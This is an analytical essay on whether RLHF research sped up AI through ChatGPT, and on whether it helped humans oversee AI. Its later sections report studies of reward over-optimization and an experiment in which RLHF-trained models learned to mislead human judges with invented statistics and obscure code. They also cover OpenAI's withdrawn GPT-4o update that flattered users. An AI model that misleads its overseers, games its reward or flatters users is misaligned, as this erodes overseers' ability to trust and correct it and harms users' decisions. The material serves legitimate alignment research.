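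In the discussion of Christiano's essay, another commenter argued that if people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work on it made no difference to alignment, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano rejected both claims, replying that the main effect of most science and engineering is to get something done sooner or in a different way. He added that if the work did speed up AI, one would still have to weigh that harm against its benefits.

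His reply is correct, but it also weakens his defense, because replaceability reduces the benefits of early RLHF research as well as its harms. If the method would have arrived a year later without his team, the team can take credit for a year's head start on safety research but is also responsible for whatever effect that head start had on commercial AI.

Christiano named a version of this problem as the most compelling argument against the value of his work. He had expected debate and task decomposition to start giving interesting results with a smaller version of GPT-3, but he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Most follow-up work on RLHF performed poorly until models had improved beyond GPT-3. The team could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked in the meantime on approaches better suited to small models.

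### From ten billion dollars to a number of weeks

At first Christiano and Habryka seemed to disagree widely about how much investment ChatGPT had caused. Christiano called it unreasonable to credit ChatGPT with $10 billion of investment that would not otherwise have happened. He thought it had probably not raised even OpenAI's valuation by that much, since investors also valued GPT-4, the coding model Codex and the image generator DALL-E. He asked how much Habryka expected people to invest in AI in 2023, and how much that total could vary.

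Habryka guessed that the total was between $200 billion and $500 billion, with about $100 billion going to new companies and the rest spent inside organizations such as Google and Microsoft. He thought the total varied by around 50% from year to year, and that about half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, depended on which products took off. His $10 billion figure was 8% to 20% of that amount, which seemed about right to him for the biggest AI product in years.

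Once Christiano understood how broadly Habryka was defining investment, he said he was probably happy to agree. Ten billion dollars is 5% of $200 billion and 2% of $500 billion. He even corrected Habryka's arithmetic in Habryka's favor. When many independent causes affect a total, their variances add up, and variance is the square of the typical effect. One hundred causes that each move investment by $10 billion produce a standard deviation of

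√(100 × 10²) = 100,

or $100 billion, not $1,000 billion. There is room for many more effects of this size than Habryka had assumed. If products cause a typical variation of $50 billion, for example, a $10 billion effect accounts for (10/50)², or 4%, of the variance, instead of 20%.

Another commenter thought Habryka's total was too high. If each of four technology companies invested $50 billion, and each researcher cost $300,000 in salary and twice that in equipment, each company would need about 55,000 people working on AI, out of a total staff of only 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter guessed that the big companies would invest around $50 billion between them. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for new companies gives $150 billion, and the $10 billion attributed to ChatGPT is nearly 7% of that. The smaller total makes ChatGPT's share larger, unless the $10 billion was also too high.

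The next step was to turn money into time. Christiano guessed that a 2–5% increase in total investment could bring human-level AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Taking everything into account, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed it by between one and four weeks. Habryka put the figure at 8 to 16 weeks. The difference came mainly from two assumptions:

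| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment because of ChatGPT | About $10 billion | About $10 billion |
| Effect of each extra dollar on timelines | About average | 3 to 5 times the average |
| Chance that ChatGPT greatly changed the race between companies | No separate estimate | Low, but enough to raise the average |
| Delay without ChatGPT's release | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |

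Habryka expected much of the new money to go directly toward building human-level AI, while a lot of ordinary AI investment pays for applications. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by Habryka's three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks, so this assumption explains most of the gap between their estimates. The rest comes from the small chance of a much larger effect on competition. Habryka called his multiplier a guess and said he was hugely uncertain about it. After UBS published its estimate of ChatGPT's growth, he raised his estimate of the product's impact by another 50%.

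All these figures are for ChatGPT as a whole. To estimate RLHF's effect, we multiply them by the share of ChatGPT's impact that came from RLHF, and then by the chance that nobody else would have supplied an equally good method in time. Habryka put RLHF's share at half or more, and half of his 8 to 16 weeks is 4 to 8 weeks. If there was a three-in-four chance that others would have supplied such a method, the expected effect falls to one or two weeks. If RLHF accounted for only a fifth of ChatGPT's impact, which is closer to Christiano's view, the same three-in-four chance reduces his 1 to 4 weeks to less than two days. The fifth and the three-in-four are illustrative, but they show how modest disagreements at each step multiply into a large one.

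Christiano later added a footnote estimating his personal effect. His wild guess was that between 2017 and 2020 he was among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, though not among the top ten. He thought he had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and shortened timelines by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. Both cover his work on early language models as well as RLHF. He wrote that this was in some sense a big acceleration and that it would be wrong to dismiss it as unimportant.

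### When a small push stays small

Conjecture's main objection to these small numbers is that progress is exponential at first, so a slight increase now can have large consequences later. Its post illustrates this with a hypothetical graph in which an early boost brings the first lethal AI significantly closer. Whether the objection holds depends on the kind of boost.

Suppose that AI capability, however one measures it, grows exponentially at a rate g. A single boost that raises capability by a fraction ε brings every later milestone forward by

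ln(1 + ε) / g.

If capability doubles every year, g is about 0.69, and a 5% boost brings each milestone forward by about 26 days. The formula does not include the distance to the milestone, so this gap in time stays the same, even though the gap in capability between the two curves grows every year, as Conjecture says.

If the boost raises the growth rate instead, the gap in time widens. If progress becomes permanently 2% faster, a milestone that was ten years away arrives after 10/1.02 years, about ten weeks early, and one that was twenty years away arrives about twenty weeks early. Both men's estimates make sense in these terms. Christiano treated ChatGPT mostly as a one-time event that moved investment forward, and said it would be more reasonable to ask how many dollars had moved and how far. Habryka thought ChatGPT might have permanently changed how hard companies compete.

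Conjecture also made a moral argument that doesn't depend on the shape of the curve. If every alignment researcher excuses an acceleration because it is small, the accelerations add up. And since companies, investors and journals all reward progress in capabilities, people will find arguments for it more easily than arguments against it. Conjecture wanted an overwhelming case before anyone advanced capabilities for the sake of alignment. That standard seems reasonable for a researcher choosing a project, but it doesn't help estimate what effect RLHF had.

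### The overhang argument

Christiano also argued that a delay would have done less good than it seems. If nobody had made language models useful, people would have kept underestimating them, and an overhang of unused potential would have built up. Once people noticed it, progress would have been faster and more abrupt. He argued that spending, too, can rise more suddenly when a company starts from a small budget. He would rather the first AI systems able to transform society cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion. He also believed that most effective safety work will happen when researchers can study systems close to the dangerous kind, so extra time early on is worth less than extra time near the end. He concluded that these effects would cancel most, though not all, of the benefit of slowing down by avoiding RLHF.

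Schulman similarly told Patel that he preferred releasing frequent small improvements to models over a long lockdown followed by a sudden release, which he compared to a buildup of potential energy.

Conjecture replied that there is no clear line between removing an overhang and discovering new capabilities. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step before it answers. A small circle of people who played AI Dungeon, a text game built on a language model, knew the technique for a few years before it became widely known. Laboratories then trained models to reason this way, which made the models considerably more capable. Conjecture believed the years of obscurity had drastically slowed progress. It added that nobody can tell in advance which abilities are safe to bring out in which model.

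The overhang argument works best for things that would have accumulated without interest in language models. Chips, for instance, were improving partly because of demand from video games and cryptocurrency, and would have continued to improve. But much of what makes today's models powerful resulted from interest in language models, including specialized data centers, large research teams and their experiments. If ChatGPT had come later, much of this would have come later too, leaving less unused potential to release.

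AI spending and progress did not begin to level off in 2025 and 2026, which is some evidence that the effect of the early excitement had not worn off. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects that year, up 77% from 2025. METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, estimated in January 2026 that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Later estimates by other organizations are closer to four months, still faster than the long-run trend.

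This is a point against the hope that drawing attention to AI early would make later progress gradual. It doesn't refute Christiano's claim, because progress might have been even more abrupt if people had noticed later. His argument about spending also looks stronger now than in 2023. A company that already spends over a hundred billion dollars a year can't easily multiply its budget by ten, so there is less room for a sudden increase in spending to accelerate progress. The downside is that the world reached this level of spending sooner. Whether the benefits outweighed that depends on what safety researchers did with the systems they got early.

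Christiano also objected to slowing AI by making it less useful, an objection he described as an intuition. He compared this approach to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that paying taxes stays painful and the public opposes new ones. That might suit someone who wants lower taxes, but not someone who wants taxes to do less damage. The analogy fits RLHF only if making models obedient does not itself attract the money that makes them more powerful, which Habryka disputed.

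### Training the language models themselves

Christiano wrote that the big argument that safety researchers had done harm came from "safety-motivated folk being involved in training language models". He thought this was a stronger charge against them than their work on RLHF.

Some of the history supports him, because most of the people who wrote OpenAI's first RLHF paper on language models also worked on GPT-3. Schulman moved his team to language models because of GPT-3, so it contributed to ChatGPT through his work as well as through the models that followed. Habryka himself guessed that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had done more for AI investment than the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT.

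But safety researchers did not invent this line of work. When a commenter said that both GPT and RLHF began as alignment strategies, Christiano replied that Google researchers had introduced the transformer, the type of neural network GPT uses, for ordinary language research. Alec Radford's first work on GPT at OpenAI had no connection to alignment either. The commenter looked into it and agreed. The charge therefore has to be that safety-minded people joined the effort to scale up language models and sped it up. As with RLHF, this depends on whether others would have done the same work without them, but there are fewer dates to use as evidence.

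### Nielsen's verdict

The best-known outside assessment is *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (September 2023), in which the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen called practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist". He wrote that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that users easily provoked into terrible behavior, newspapers would still be giving AI minor mentions on their inside pages. Alignment techniques, he argued, make AI more attractive to customers, more profitable for investors and more acceptable to governments. He admired the honesty of Christiano's essay but thought Christiano was only partly facing up to how much his work would hasten dangerous systems.

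Nielsen described a dilemma in which researchers can make progress on safety only by working on real systems, but that work also speeds up the systems' development. He said he was torn, and did not conclude that people should stop. By June 2025 his view had hardened. In a postscript to *ASI existential risk*, an essay published that April, Nielsen (2025) wrote that RLHF had played a crucial role in the launch of ChatGPT, which helped start "a furious race" to build superhuman AI. He now feared that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic had made a catastrophe more likely, and said he desperately hoped he was wrong.

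Nielsen also worried about a different kind of overhang from Christiano's. He thought well-behaved commercial models allow dangerous capabilities to build up out of sight, faster than public institutions can prepare for them. Christiano, by contrast, thought making models useful early reveals what they can do. Both could be right about the same model, since a polite chatbot shows the public that AI can write code but not what a less restricted version could help someone do.

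Nielsen's argument is a convincing general account of why companies pay for alignment work, but it is weaker evidence about this particular research because Tay is the wrong comparison. Without RLHF, OpenAI would have tried other ways to improve its chatbot's behavior, including the repeated editing that Schulman described. Nielsen didn't estimate how well those would have worked or who else would have developed RLHF. In the same footnote as his "few days" estimate, Christiano wrote that people overestimate RLHF's practical effect on models compared with the alternatives. He also thought that bringing a ChatGPT-style awakening forward by a week would not do major harm and might even be good.

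### Dividing the credit

Habryka and Christiano disagreed partly about how to assign credit. Christiano argued that OpenAI's existence, Microsoft's willingness to invest, Google's early caution about scaling and the unexpected success of transformers had all affected AI investment too. He complained that crediting each of them as generously as Habryka credited RLHF would produce an absurd total of far more than 100%.

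A commenter pointed out that counterfactual effects often add up to more than the total. If two people found a company that neither would have founded alone, each has a counterfactual effect equal to the whole company, and the sum is twice what they created. The opposite happens when causes can replace each other. If either of two laboratories would have developed RLHF without the other, neither has any counterfactual effect, although between them they developed it.

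ChatGPT seems to have needed several ingredients at once, so the lack of any one could have delayed it. But RLHF had at least a partial substitute in repeated supervised training, which would have shortened the delay. Without the summarization research, a similar product would most likely have appeared some months later, given Schulman's account of the alternatives and since DeepMind, Anthropic and Google were all working on assistants or chatbots by 2022. The delay to human-level AI would have been shorter still, unless ChatGPT permanently changed how companies compete.

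No experiment can confirm these figures, and the people who produced them called most of them guesses. The figures are mainly useful for showing which beliefs the conclusion depends on. Someone who thinks that ChatGPT moved investment forward by a few months, and that other researchers would soon have matched it, can't consistently claim that the research shortened timelines by years, but the effect is not negligible if Habryka's multiplier is right.

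Habryka says he had been predicting since about 2021 that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI, and later events support him. OpenAI's customers preferred the models that came from this research, and the company's most successful product used the method. Christiano may be right that a substitute would have worked nearly as well, but companies adopted RLHF once chatbots began to make money, which fits Habryka's prediction.

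## Did the research help humans oversee AI?

Christiano's defense of his research depends on what safety researchers gained in exchange for any acceleration of AI. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he argued that they can't make much progress on the harder problems of alignment until they have basic solutions. A warning that RLHF will someday fail in an exotic way persuades few people if nobody has built RLHF or seen the failure, and even fewer while models misbehave in ordinary, unrelated ways. Building the method also lets researchers answer questions they can't settle by argument, such as how much human feedback it needs. Much of the earlier alignment research, he wrote, was necessary only if learning from people took an impractical amount of feedback.

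Christiano also pointed out that debate and recursive reward modeling, like RLHF, need a reward learned from an expensive judge. He argued that people who turn one theory into a working system learn how to do it with the next. His example was a disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, who he said often dismissed plans as too complicated to work in practice. Christiano thought some of those plans were not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the raters, and that engineers could reach them in small steps.

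### Objections and replies

Critics worry that RLHF trains a model to stop doing things that look bad but leaves harmful behavior that looks fine, without the symptoms that might have alerted people to it. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or train a model with a weak judge and have a stronger judge check the results. He thought RLHF made realistic failures easier to produce, including models that mislead their overseers.

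A related worry is that RLHF gives companies a false sense of security, so they don't look for deeper solutions. Christiano answered that without early research, a company that ran into these problems would adopt RLHF later or patch them with cruder methods. He thought it unreasonably optimistic to expect superficial problems to force people to find deep fixes.

The most sweeping objection is that training on human evaluations can never make very powerful systems safe, even if AI helps the evaluators. Christiano conceded that this would be a powerful argument if it were true, because most of the benefits of the research would not be real. But he thought nearly all the arguments for it applied only to systems beyond human level, and that nobody knew how far beyond. He considered it an open empirical question whether models would learn to deceive people despite simple countermeasures. He wrote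 that the existing arguments could make this plausible but could not justify 90% confidence rather than 50%. He also thought researchers might be able to improve RLHF fundamentally.

He did not regard all progress on RLHF as progress on alignment. Among other things, he wanted to see work on training AI systems to give more correct answers where people can't easily judge the results and no other feedback is available. That is close to the definition of scalable oversight, so it's a fair standard for judging the work that followed.

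### Measuring over-optimization

The best evidence for the first benefit is a study of RLHF's best-known failure, in which human approval falls while the reward model's scores keep rising. The 2020 team had seen this happen, but measuring it precisely would have taken a huge number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They called it the "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They had it judge 100,000 pairs of outputs, then trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those choices. Finally, they optimized policies against the proxies and measured how the gold score changed.

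Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the one it started from. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score R followed one formula for best-of-N, which picks the highest-scoring of N outputs, and another for reinforcement learning:

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-N,

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

α describes how much quality improves as the policy starts to move, and β how fast the gains erode. Each method has its own values of both. For best-of-N, quality peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to its starting level at d = α/β. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a divergence of 4, and the gain is gone at d = 4, a divergence of 16. The divergence of best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, so here quality peaks when the reward model chooses among about 150 outputs. With more candidates, the chosen output gets a higher proxy score but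 is worse on average. The researchers chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, then tested its predictions with N up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but repeating the same ones four times made no difference. A larger policy gained less from optimization but did not exploit the reward model any more than a smaller one. The KL penalty, one of the 2020 team's main safeguards, acted like stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though the researchers warned that this could depend on their settings.

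Random error in the reward model explains only part of the decline. If each proxy score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed, the share of an output's apparent advantage that is real is

Var(X) / [Var(X) + Var(Z)].

If the noise varies as much as true quality, half of the apparent gain is real. Noise of this kind makes progress slower than it looks but can't reverse it. But the gold score fell, so either the errors had a different distribution or the policy was exploiting a more systematic flaw in the proxy.

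Gao and colleagues used prompts, example answers and the reward model from the earlier InstructGPT work, and their results help developers predict when further optimization will do harm. Researchers still build on those results. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) names the 2022 study as its closest predecessor, notes that the study found no explicit law for the number of comparisons, and adds that the same rise and fall occurs in methods that have no reward model. But the 2022 study couldn't show what happens when human judges are wrong, because its gold model was right by definition.

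### Convincing people and being right

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) separated problems that better practice could address, such as careless labelers, from fundamental ones that would require something other than RLHF. They considered it fundamental that people judge difficult work badly and that models can mislead them. A reward model learns what people approve of, so a policy can be rewarded for work that looks good but isn't. They cited an experiment by Saunders and others in which people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries of passages. Christiano had never expected plain RLHF to be enough either, but he was more hopeful than Casper and colleagues that the fixes would build on it.

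*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval makes models more convincing without making them more correct. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which the researchers could check with an average of 34 tests per problem. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on examples, then trained them with PPO.

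For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one that imitated human judgments of similar arguments and one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots' answers. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people checked programs with only two or three simple tests of their own.

The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students who knew Python, who had ten minutes for each program. They were paid more for correct verdicts and did not know which model had produced the output. Correctness barely improved after RLHF, but approval rose:

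| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after RLHF | Incorrect outputs accepted, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific judgments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first setup, the readers ended up doing worse than chance. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. The models had become better at defending wrong answers with invented statistics and consistent arguments. Their programs were harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed every test the students wrote. A method that had almost perfectly detected bad behavior deliberately planted in another model did little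 better than guessing on these models.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later disputed what this showed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, they reported that the code cut the stories to under 500 tokens before giving them to the policy, which left 86% to 88% of the examples without enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no story at all. When they reran the original setup, the policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

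They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model that could take in the whole text, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but withheld the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They tested only the Chatbot Arena setup and did not repeat the human study. They also accepted that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

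In a reply published with the critique, the original team said that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs. They had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. That is a reasonable way to model such people, and it resembles how labelers in 2021 judged book summaries without consulting the book. But it doesn't justify withholding the story from the policy, which could then rarely work out the right answer and had little to learn except how to sound right. The experiment therefore shows that models trained this way can badly mislead people, though its percentages are a poor estimate of what happens in ordinary RLHF.

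The dispute also supports Christiano's prediction about studying failures. Researchers could produce a misleading model with standard tools, and others could find the flaw in the experiment by running the code.

### The update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, because it flattered users. The update also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its later *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

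The company's tests had not caught this. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company launched the update because users had responded well. It finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. It changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to reduce the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

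Asking users whether they liked the update was a weak check on a model that OpenAI had partly trained to be liked. Casper and colleagues had warned two years earlier that when human approval is used for both training and evaluation, the two tend to fail together. Users can easily tell whether an answer is pleasant, but finding out whether its advice was good mainly takes more time, rather than more expertise.

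The episode supports the critics' worry about false security, since OpenAI trusted favorable numbers over its own testers' doubts. It also fits Christiano's view that researchers learn from building real systems, because the company recognized the problem within days and added tests for flattery. But flattery is fairly easy to notice once millions of people are using a model, and a fault that users couldn't recognize might have lasted much longer. OpenAI published no experiment that separated the effect of the thumbs-up ratings from that of the other changes.

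### Book summaries after 2021

The 2021 team split books up partly because its models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. That obstacle has largely gone. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared summaries that models wrote from the full text of books with summaries they wrote from memory, given only the title and author. Some of the books were as long as *The Count of Monte Cristo*, which takes up to about 600,000 tokens, nearly 300 times the old limit. The same models evaluated the summaries, so the experiment did not address how people could check them.

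Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, did have people check. They hired 14 readers who had already read one or more recent books for pleasure, and collected five model-written summaries of each of 26 books published in 2023 or 2024. GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 separate claims. The readers, who had the full text to consult, marked whether each claim was faithful to the book:

| Model | Text processed at once (tokens) | Claims rated faithful |
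|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9% |

Claude 3 Opus still made about two claims per summary that readers did not rate as fully faithful. GPT-4 did as well with small pieces of text as GPT-4 Turbo did with long ones, so processing more text at once did not guarantee a more accurate summary. But this compares two different models, and all five models are now old. Readers also complained that summaries left out important events and themes. Even the best models overemphasized the ends of books, while the 2021 model had focused on the beginnings.

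Checking was still expensive. Each reader was paid $200 and spent about 11 hours checking five summaries of one book, on top of the time already spent reading it. Refuting about half of the false claims they analyzed required indirect reasoning about the story. Kim and colleagues also tested models as checkers. The best method, giving Claude 3 Opus the entire book and one claim at a time, scored 58.2 out of 100 at identifying unfaithful claims, on a measure that penalizes both missed errors and false accusations. The researchers considered it too unreliable to replace people. A newer benchmark, *LongNovel* (2026), tests how well models detect errors in summaries of 16,000 to 100,000 tokens of a novel, where finding a mistake requires comparing several chapters.

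Splitting a summary into claims makes the judge's task smaller, much as splitting the book made the model's task smaller in 2021. *LongEval* (2023) provides evidence that this helps. When people judged short units such as clauses, the standard deviation of their faithfulness scores fell from 18.5 to 6.8. *LongEval* also found that 73% of 162 papers on long summaries included no human evaluation of the models' output.

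Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, found a related problem. People judging a whole summary seemed to call it faithful when most of its sentences were, even if one contained an error. The researchers inferred this partly from ratings by five language models, but a manual review confirmed that many approved summaries contained mistakes. The labelers in 2020 and 2021 also gave overall judgments. A reward model trained on such judgments might give a high score to an otherwise good summary with one invented detail, although neither team tested this.

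Recursive summarizing is still in use. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) applies it to books too long for a model's input, and *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) tests improved versions on recent literary works. *BookAsSumQA* and *FABLES* prompt existing models to summarize the pieces and merge the results. They don't train a model on human judgments of every step, which is what made the 2021 project an experiment in oversight.

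### Help for the judge, and when it arrived

By 2024 researchers had tried several ways of using models to help people evaluate other models, including task decomposition, critiques, debate and automatically generated test cases. Wen and colleagues, who list these methods, noted that most of the studies had not tested the assistance on subtle errors that mislead people, where judges need it most. The results for debate are more encouraging. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had models argue over questions about a story that the judges could not read in full. Debate raised accuracy to about 76% for language-model judges and about 88% for human judges. AI assistance can therefore improve human verdicts, at least when the judge only has to choose between two answers.

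These projects have close ties to the summarization research. Jan Leike, who took over Christiano's team, co-wrote a 2024 paper on models that help catch bugs in other models' code. Geoffrey Irving continued to work on human feedback at DeepMind. Making RLHF practical plausibly made them better at this work, as Christiano predicted, but there is no comparison group to confirm it. The same experience went into InstructGPT and ChatGPT. In its 2025 account of how it trains ChatGPT, OpenAI lists rewards for correct, helpful, safe and well-liked answers, but mentions neither debate nor task decomposition. It may still use them to help its human judges.

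Help for judges also came later than Christiano had planned because, he admitted, debate and decomposition needed models about 100 times larger than he had expected. He had been counting on models the size of Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models that OpenAI sold. The book project's results fit this explanation, since human feedback helped its 6-billion-parameter model less than its 175-billion-parameter one. For years, the oversight schemes that were supposed to build on RLHF could make little use of it. The argument that the work could have waited is therefore strongest against the claim that later proposals needed the same parts.

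This argument is weaker against the claim that researchers had to build RLHF to study how it fails. Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments on a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, so they could learn how over-optimization grows without a model 100 times the size of Curie. But they needed a reward model good enough to stand in for people, and they took theirs from InstructGPT.
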